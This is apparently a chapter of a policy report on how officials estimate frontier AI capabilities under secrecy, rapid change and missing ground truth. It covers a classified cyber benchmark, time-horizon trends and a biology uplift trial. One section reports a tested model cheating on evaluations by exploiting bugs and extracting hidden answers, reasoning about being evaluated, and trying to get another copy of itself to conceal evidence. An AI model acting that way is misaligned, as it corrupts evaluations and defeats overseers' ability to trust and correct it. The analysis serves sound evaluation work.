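The two dissenters on the 2028 question had low confidence because they had not seen the developers' unreleased models. An official who had seen them might be more confident, but the developers might forbid her to explain why. Much of the best evidence about frontier models is secret, and its holders keep it secret for different reasons.

Governments classify information to keep it from foreign states and criminals. A test of hacking ability might use unrepaired software flaws, and publishing the test would give attackers a list of them. Companies keep their training methods and unreleased models confidential to protect themselves from rivals, and sometimes from embarrassment. Testers withhold test items so that models can't train on them. A model that would get 40% on fresh questions will score 58% if it has memorised the answers to 30%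 of the test. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, launched a testbed that uses withheld data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

| Kind of secrecy | Who can usually see the evidence | When the reason for it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| State classification | Officials and contractors with a security clearance | When the flaw or the intelligence source no longer needs protection, which can take decades |
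| Company confidentiality | Employees, and outsiders who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Often within a year or two, once newer models have replaced the old ones |
| Withheld test items | The testers | When the testers retire the test |

A remedy for one kind of secrecy may not work for another. For example, the highest security clearance doesn't give an intelligence analyst the right to read OpenAI's training records. An intelligence agency also can't name its past informants the way a testing institute can publish last year's questions.

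### What an estimate loses

Suppose a classified estimate contains a mistake that any competent reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing. If three cleared reviewers read it separately, there is a 49% chance that at least one notices the mistake. With 20 outside readers, the chance would be 99%. Real readers share blind spots, so the true difference is smaller. But some mistakes about AI take an unusual specialist to spot, and a group of 20 is more likely to include that specialist.

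Secrecy also makes replication harder. In the invented hacking test, the model completed only 12% of the tasks, and some of the most useful evidence came from a second team with better tools. If the government had classified the tasks and the developer had withdrawn the model after a month, there might have been no second team, and the staff could not have ruled out weak elicitation.

Secrecy also makes it harder to resolve disagreements with outside experts. An expert might put the chance of some event at 10% while the staff, who have read a secret report, put it at 40%. They can't tell her about the report, so she doesn't know whether they have good evidence or have made an error. If what they read has an ordinary explanation, she can't point it out. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, the people who knew most about centrifuges worked for the government and had clearances, while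 on AI the person who could supply the ordinary explanation may well work at a university or a rival developer.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American attempt to base decisions about AI on classified tests is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that crosses a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't define the term any further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

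Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help officials choose those partners. In the order, this period comes before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer, although press accounts often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*.

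The order disclaims any power to require a licence, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts. Officials may have had excellent reasons for restricting the models, but while the evidence is secret, outsiders can't tell whether they acted for security or out of a grudge, and officials who acted honestly can't prove it.

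Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit in September over the lack of disclosure. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked who had access to it. The usual reasons for secrecy do not obviously apply to an unclassified document that three competing companies have already seen in draft.

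Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell from this whether the model passed easily or alarmed its testers.

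### The case for classifying the benchmark

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, and the White House did not respond to CBS News, so the public case for it comes mostly from others. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that an early look at new models could help the government's own hacking and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. IBM quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI as saying that the government knows about threats companies can't see. A test based on a foreign intelligence service's real methods would probably be more realistic than one an academic could write, and officials could hardly use such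 material in public.

These are good reasons for hiding the tasks, but they are weaker for the threshold and barely apply to the number of models tested. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares the benchmark to export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules and classified only its methods of assessment. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a company chooses its key length and knows it exactly, whereas it can only estimate a model's hacking ability by testing. A developer that knew the threshold might not try very hard to reach it in testing. Officials could still describe in words what kind of ability counts, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. Developers would then know when to expect a review, without criminals learning anything useful.

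Semafor suggests a less flattering explanation, that the government doesn't yet have much to hide. In that case, secrecy would mainly protect officials from embarrassment. Outsiders can't rule this out, and neither can most members of Congress, since the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for them.

### Setter and judge

The order gives a final "determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials first, but it is unclear what the director determines. The sentence follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold or decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists and Hickok read it the second way, under which the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it. The first reading is no better, because the order would then name nobody to apply the threshold.

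The Treasury and CISA share the job of writing the standard, but they may be weak partners. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which includes the full text of its memo on the order, describes two possible errors. The director might wrongly label a model, which would delay its developer needlessly, or might miss a dangerous model, which the developer would then release without the necessary safeguards. Secrecy makes the second error harder to catch. Officials may share their assessments with developers, so a developer can complain about a label it thinks is wrong, but it has no reason to complain when a dangerous model passes.

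The federation also expects secrecy to discourage companies from taking part. A developer can't examine the test or check that the NSA treats its rivals the same way, so it may decide that a voluntary review isn't worth the trouble. Companies that distrust the government would be the most likely to decline, so the government would learn the least about them.

Under the memo's plan to use federally funded research centres as assessors, a centre would run the tests itself and grade the result for each standard as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The third grade is a good idea, because a result like the 12% score often doesn't settle the question, and a scale with only two grades would hide that. The centre's report would also give later investigators a record from outside the NSA to compare with the director's decision.

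However, the centre would take the benchmark as given. If the agencies set the threshold too high, the centre will accurately report that a dangerous model falls below it, which is another reason to have the centre check the test first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, the centres' long relationships with their sponsors are "presumed" to help them give objective advice, but that presumption is least safe when the sponsor's own test is in question.

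The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the centres would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year afterwards. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the later figure works out to about $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. The Federation prefers the centres to CAISSI partly because CAISSI's budget is so small, but giving CAISSI the same money would multiply that budget several times over. The bigger obstacle is probably the Federation's other reason, that the order keeps authority among national security agencies, and CAISSI isn't one of them.

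### Checking Anthropic's 26%

The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so it would be of little help in answering the 2028 question about months-long research projects. The closest evidence comes from the AI laboratories' measurements of their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

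Nobody outside the company can reproduce the 26% figure because the records of the work are confidential. An official with access to them could learn a lot in a few weeks.

She would start with the unit of measurement. If Claude led 26 pieces of work that took a day each and people led 74 that took ten days each, Claude would have led 26% of the pieces but only about 3% of the working time.

Next she would check the model's ratings. She could ask specialists to rate 200 randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the model's answers, which would give a figure accurate to within about six percentage points. Suppose the comparison shows that the model correctly labels 90% of the work Claude led, but also labels 10% of the work people led as Claude's. The true share would then be 20%, not the reported 26%. If the model mislabelled 20% of the work people led, the true share would be under 9%.

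The February figure offers some reassurance. A rater that credited Claude with 10% of people's work would have reported at least 10% in February, even if Claude had led nothing. Large errors in August are therefore plausible only if something changed between the two months. Anthropic may have switched to a different rating model, or Claude and its human colleagues may now share so much work that it is hard to say who led. The official could test the first possibility by having the August rater assess February's records.

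For the 2028 question, she would care most about the longest projects. Claude could lead 26% of the work without finishing anything that takes a person more than three days, and leading under supervision is different from working without human decisions. So she should ask for the ten longest projects that Claude led and count the human decisions in each. She should also look at the projects that failed and ask whether an unreleased model does better.

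Suppose she finds a three-week project that Claude completed with no human decisions after the choice of topic. The analyst in the earlier example hoped to see this indicator by June 2027, and it would raise her estimate from 35% to 55%. But she had expected a developer to publish it, and this developer has shown it to her on condition that she not publish it.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual practice of publishing a public version of a classified estimate could also work for company secrets. The public version should give the same likelihood, confidence and dissents as the secret one, which the 2002 white paper on Iraq failed to do. In this case the official would publish the 55% figure and say that confidential company information had raised it from 35%.

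With both figures, outsiders can work out how much weight the official gave the hidden evidence. Her odds rose from 0.54 to 1.22, so the evidence multiplied them by about 2.3. An expert who started at 20%, and who trusts the official's judgement of the evidence, can multiply her own odds by the same factor and arrive at 36%. An expert who has already heard about the project from a friend at the company shouldn't do this, because she would be counting the same evidence twice. The main drawback is that the size of the change reveals information. If only one developer had given the official access, every rival would know whose model had improved. The official could describe the change more vaguely, but readers would learn less.

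Cleared reviewers can look at the evidence itself, but they are scarce, clearances often take months, and the agency that wants a favourable review may also control the reviewer's access. Hickok suspects that even the people who build a model may not learn how it scored unless they have a clearance. A reviewer usually can't publish her reasons, but the assessment body could promise in advance to publish whether she agrees with the assessment. Readers will have more reason to trust her agreement if she has disagreed before.

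On-site access is better suited to company secrets. Reviewers read the records and run their tests on the developer's premises, and take away only their conclusions. The Congressional Research Service sees a risk that, under the executive order, sensitive details of many companies' models would collect in federal systems and attract hackers. On-site access reduces that risk too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to something more limited. Besides hiring the external auditors, according to CNA, each will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor hired by the company may see only what the company chooses to show, so an assessment body would do better to send its own people, and to rotate them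 before they start to think like the developer's staff.

Testers can publish their method while keeping the questions secret. They can explain how they wrote and scored the tasks, what tools and how much time the model had, and how skilled people scored on them, and they can print a few sample tasks. They can also lend the full set to another institute, so that the UK AI Security Institute, for instance, could repeat an American test. Once they retire a test, they can publish all of it so that outsiders can look for faults, although this check comes late. The main expense is writing new tasks. The NSA could do the same with part of its classified benchmark, since a task built on a software flaw is much less sensitive once nearly everyone has installed the patch.

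The simplest remedy is to state publicly that dissent exists. The NSA director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, and the government could announce whether any of them disagreed with a decision, without giving the reasons. Readers would know that the decision was contested but not how close it was, and a developer unhappy with the decision would know whom to lobby. De Mooy also wants annual figures for how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the NSA had reviewed 25 models and labelled none of them, Congress would know to ask where it had set the threshold. CAISSI no longer publishes its own results, so even those few numbers would be a clear improvement.

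## Fast technical change: how long an estimate stays valid

Openness helps outsiders check an estimate on the day it appears, but the models keep improving afterwards. An estimate's useful life is the time until the quantity it rests on has moved enough to change the judgement. If that quantity is the time horizon, staff can work out the useful life roughly. A horizon that doubles every *T* months grows over *t* months by a factor of:

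> 2^(t ÷ T)

If horizons double every four months, they double during a 120-day study like the Super Intelligence Force's, and a year-old estimate is too low by a factor of eight. If they double every seven months, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 during the study, and a year-old estimate is too low by a factor of about 3.3.

Staff also need to decide how much growth a judgement can absorb before it changes. If *k* is that factor, then:

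> useful life = T × log₂ k

Suppose an analyst writes that the best model has a 50% time horizon of six hours and would fail more often than not at a break-in that takes a skilled person 24 hours. The horizon would have to double twice to change her judgement, so the judgement stays valid for eight months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower one. She should count from the day of the tests, since a report that spends three months in review will be valid for only another five or 11 months.

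A forecast goes out of date differently. The 35% estimate for the 2028 question is already based on horizons doubling every four months, so growth at that rate doesn't make it outdated. It needs revising if growth departs from that rate, which takes time to notice. After four months, horizons would have grown by a factor of 2 if they double every four months and 1.6 if they double every six, a difference that is hard to detect with current tests. After a year, the factors would be 8 and 4.

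An eightfold rise in the time horizon does not imply an eightfold rise in risk. If criminals can profit from any model that handles a three-hour break-in, growth from two hours to four matters a great deal, but growth from four to eight may matter little until it exposes better-defended companies. Risk also depends on how many criminals can get the model and how fast their targets repair flaws. METR (2026), the research non-profit that devised the time horizon, notes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

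Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone, partly because the tasks are so artificial. That goes too far, since a model that can't finish a one-hour hacking exercise is unlikely to manage a week-long attack. But he is right that officials need other evidence to judge the risk. They can use the growth factor for the more modest purpose of deciding when to reopen an estimate.

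### A trend that changed twice in six months

In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its staff internally revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* made the revised figure public in May and added that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

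The gap between the two trends grows quickly. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After a year of growth, that task length would be 45 minutes on the first trend and 94 minutes on the second. After two years, the second figure would be more than four times the first.

Some of the drop from eight months to 4.7 may come from the choice of starting date. AISI calculated the 4.7-month figure using data from late 2024 onward, when models that reason step by step before answering first appeared, but it gives no starting date for the eight-month figure. The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on one unusual model, because leaving out any single model gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also received a newer version of Mythos Preview after it had reported on the first. That version became the first model to complete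 both of AISI's simulated network attacks, so part of AISI's assessment went out of date without any new model coming out.

It would be unfair to expect an analyst in November 2025 to have predicted Mythos Preview. She did have reasons to doubt that eight months would hold, though. Only a few models supported the figure, and METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found a seven-month doubling time since 2019 but warned that growth might have sped up since 2024. A good estimate could have read:

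> The length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every eight months. The doubling time over the next year is likely (55–80%) to be between four and ten months. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have tested few models on few long tasks, and because tests of software skills suggest that growth has sped up. We used results available on 1 November 2025. This estimate expires on 1 May 2026. We will review it sooner if the longest time horizon we have measured doubles before 1 February.

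In those three months, the horizon would grow by 30% with an eight-month doubling time and by less than 70% with a four-month one, so a doubling would be strong evidence that the range was wrong. A minister who read this would have been prepared for a doubling time of 4.7 months, and would have known to ask for a new estimate the month AISI reported that both trends no longer held.

### When a measure runs out

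METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this requires a mix of tasks the model can and can't do. Once the model solves some of the hardest tasks, testers can tell that it is better than its predecessors but have trouble telling by how much. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

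METR had anticipated the problem. In a February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, on 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that displays its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

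AISI ran into the same limit. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI restricts how much text a model can process on each task. Without that restriction, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The restriction keeps new models comparable with old ones, but the resulting figures describe how models perform under a restriction that a well-funded attacker wouldn't accept.

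An official who sees "at least 16 hours" in May and again in September could easily misread this as a sign that progress has stalled if she isn't told that the test has reached its limit.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to press accounts, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

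The models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR still rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Given these results, the analyst would have to reopen her 2028 estimate straight away, but it isn't obvious which way she should move it. Her earlier arithmetic put a 2,000-hour team project within reach in May 2029, after the deadline. If she starts from 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and uses a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date becomes the end of July 2028. But the models did poorly on open-ended tasks, which supports the dissenters, who doubted that the time horizon measures research ability.

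She could also look at evidence from real work rather than a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of agents working inside the company rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length at that level of success had roughly doubled, or more, in seven months.

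Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the companies' own data and finds less dramatic progress. He calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Both accounts could be right, because a model can start to succeed at some long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. The 2028 question is whether any developer's system will complete such projects at all, so OpenAI's figures for long tasks are more directly relevant to it. Naam's figures are more useful to a minister who wants to know when companies can leave routine research to AI.

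### Expiry dates, triggers, panels and updates

Every estimate about frontier AI should have an expiry date, which takes almost no work to add. If a judgement in the Super Intelligence Force's February report rests on tests from December and holds for only one doubling, it will be out of date by April. Printing that date would at least stop an official from quoting the judgement in the autumn as if it were new. But an expiry date doesn't produce a new estimate, and it doesn't help if something important happens the week after publication.

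To deal with sudden changes, staff can name an event that triggers a review. They can use indicators they already watch, and should add one that shows the measure itself has stopped working, such as a model completing nearly all the longest tasks. However, the event has to be visible. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR then spent 11 weeks checking this inside the company. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

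Anthropic's statement may still have been right in August, and perhaps even in October, since AI was not the only cause. But much of the evidence came from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training one of them in September or October, during METR's study. An official watching only public releases would have seen no reason for a review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the study will also be hard for others to update.

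A standing panel remains responsible for its estimate. Its members remember why they chose a figure and can meet within days of a trigger, whereas a temporary task force may have disbanded. The panel still depends on testers for measurements. METR says measuring one model takes at least one or two weeks, and in early September it had still not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, which AISI had reported on in May.

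Short updates between full reports keep readers informed without repeating all the work. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and a "Key Update" followed later that year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up. From January to August, the best 50% time horizon on software and research tasks had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The update was meant to keep the full report's standards, expert input and international backing.

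The weakness of short updates is that they favor evidence that arrives quickly. Developers publish new test scores every few weeks, while researchers may need a year to find out whether AI has changed crime or employment. Bengio and his co-authors admit that effects on society are harder to evaluate. Someone who reads only the updates could think that AI's abilities are improving quickly and nothing else is happening, so each update should also list the questions on which there is no new evidence.

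### The case against frequent revision

Frequent revision can make an estimate worse, partly because it can respond to noise. METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. With a four-month doubling time, horizons grow by 19% in a month, so monthly revisions would often respond to meaningless differences.

A forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how a striking result can lead someone to overcorrect. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Then METR published its 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6. In March she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too conservative, and her new guess was over 100 hours. If the working week reported in November means about 40 hours,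 the result is at the upper end of her first forecast and well below her second. So far, a minister who ignored the revision would have been better informed, though METR has changed its tasks since then and unreleased models may do better.

Another danger is that staff will anchor on the last draft. After six rounds of small edits, they may publish a number that none of them would have chosen from scratch. Frequent revision also leaves other people less time to respond. An agency with ten days to comment on a new version will probably correct a few words, when it might have written a proper dissent in six weeks. Outside reviewers, who have other jobs, may not reply at all.

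The best reply is that an old estimate soon becomes worse than a noisy one. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the best models' true time horizons could be 0% to 60% lower than the published figures, because of uncertainty about how long its tasks take people. At worst, the published figures were 2.5 times the true ones. If horizons double every four months, an estimate is out of date by more than that factor after a little over five months. Errors that affect all models equally also matter less for trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that one plausible error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

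This reply fails once a measure has run out. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was wider than a year's growth, so staff could have revised their estimate every week and learnt nothing until METR had longer tasks. While the measure works, a review about every six months seems a reasonable compromise, with earlier ones only for named events. To limit anchoring, one analyst can write down a new figure before looking at the old one. The staff can reopen only the premises that have changed and keep the full round of outside review for once a year. They should also carry each dissent forward unless its authors withdraw it, so that nobody loses a minority view by missing a deadline. For the 2028 question, the estimate could end like this:

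> This estimate is based on evidence available on 30 November 2026 and expires on 31 May 2027. We will review it sooner if a developer or an independent tester documents an AI system completing a three-week research project with no human decisions after the choice of topic, if a new model's time horizon is more than twice what our trend predicts for its release date, or if the best model completes nearly all the longest tasks in the test we rely on. The alternative view will appear in every new version unless its authors change or withdraw it.

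## Missing ground truth: how anyone could tell whether an estimate was right

An assessment body that revises its 2028 estimate twice a year will be asked whether the old versions were accurate. To answer, staff need ground truth, which is the fact that shows whether a judgement was right.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was right. Suppose an AI system completes a months-long team project by the end of 2028. That wouldn't refute the analyst who said 35%, because she expected it about one time in three, and it wouldn't prove that the panel majority, who averaged 70%, were right. The event was twice as likely on their figure as on hers, so a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the majority by two to one. Staff need dozens of outcomes to measure calibration, and for many judgements about AI they won't have any.

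### Soon, late, hidden or never

Some estimates can be checked soon. In April and May, the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a standing panel to predict the length of task that AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR publishes this measurement, so anyone can check the forecasts early in 2027.

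Experts in the same survey also forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. Nobody will be able to score that forecast until long after the ministers who act on it have left office.

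Other answers already exist but aren't public. Anthropic's records show how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but outsiders can't use them to check METR's estimate that the pace has doubled. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Outsiders can't check that judgement either, because Anthropic redacted key findings. Such answers sometimes become public later, as the true number of Backfire bombers did after Team B had estimated it.

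Some estimates can never be checked because somebody acted on them. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert then put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.25%. The figure fell to 0.4% if the models were protected against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. If governments adopt both measures and no epidemic comes, the outcome will be consistent both with the

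 claim of officials who gave the warning that the measures worked and with their opponents' claim that there was never any danger.

Doing nothing and waiting would be a poor way to find out which estimate is right, even apart from the danger. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 98.75% if the annual risk is 1.25% and 99.6% if it is 0.4%, so one such year is only very weak evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 81 years without an epidemic to halve the odds of the higher figure relative to the lower one.

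### What a test score leaves out

A test result is a fact about what a model did in a test. Officials usually want to know what the model could do elsewhere, and the result is not ground truth for that.

A score can be too low if testers don't elicit the model's full capability. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software around it and 99.9% with special software that rival developers can't use. Both figures are accurate, but a tester who had only the standard software would not have known how much higher the model could score.

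Cheating can push a score the other way. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

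METR got three very different time horizons, depending on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have, and either assumption may be wrong. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

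METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion is a reasonable estimate, not a measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The best figure depends partly on the question. An official who wants to know whether the model can replace a programmer should look at the work it did without cheating. An official worried about hacking should also consider the cheating, because gaining access to hidden files is close to hacking.

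A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never breaks the rules in those, but breaks them in 5% of real jobs and unrecognised tests. Testers would see violations in 0.5% of tests on average, and would have a 37% chance of seeing none in 200 tests. If the model recognised no tests, they would expect to see ten violations in those 200.

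METR says it may worry more if future models misbehave much less in plain view, because they may have learned to evade detection. Team B reasoned similarly about the submarine detector that nobody could find, but METR has better grounds. Developers correct the misbehaviour they catch, so training could favour concealment. The incidents OpenAI reported also include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says a proper check would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

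### The laboratory trial

Test results can be a poor guide to performance on the real task even when nobody cheats. Naam points out that testers tend to choose tasks a program can mark, which favours tidy work over the messier work people do in their jobs.

The clearest example comes from biology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes a virology troubleshooting test in which experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Those scores might suggest that o3 could give a novice expert-level help, but the test did not measure whether novices with AI can do the laboratory work, which is closer to the real worry. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

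The forecasters got this trial's outcome wrong. Its 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. The AI group could use leading models, including o3, with the safety filters switched off. In that group, 5.2% completed all three of these core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet.

That is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. Only nine people finished the sequence, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

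Their other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew the cells successfully, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. So the trial counts heavily against a fivefold benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a small one.

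### What the trial can show about newer models

The 5.2% figure is not enough to predict how novices would do with a model from late 2026. Participants got even GPT-5 only two weeks before the end of the study. Whether the result applies to newer models depends on why the older ones helped so little.

One explanation is that the work may depend on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if participants mainly needed to see how to handle cells. If so, improving the written advice would not help much. Another possibility is that participants didn't get the best help the models could give, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

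Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and notebooks and found another explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which needs no laboratory skill. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

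If a newer model had steered all 60 participants to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because participants who chose well despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Anyone who assembled the DNA would still have had to produce the virus. The trial and its reanalysis therefore give some reason to expect newer models to help more, but they don't show how much more.

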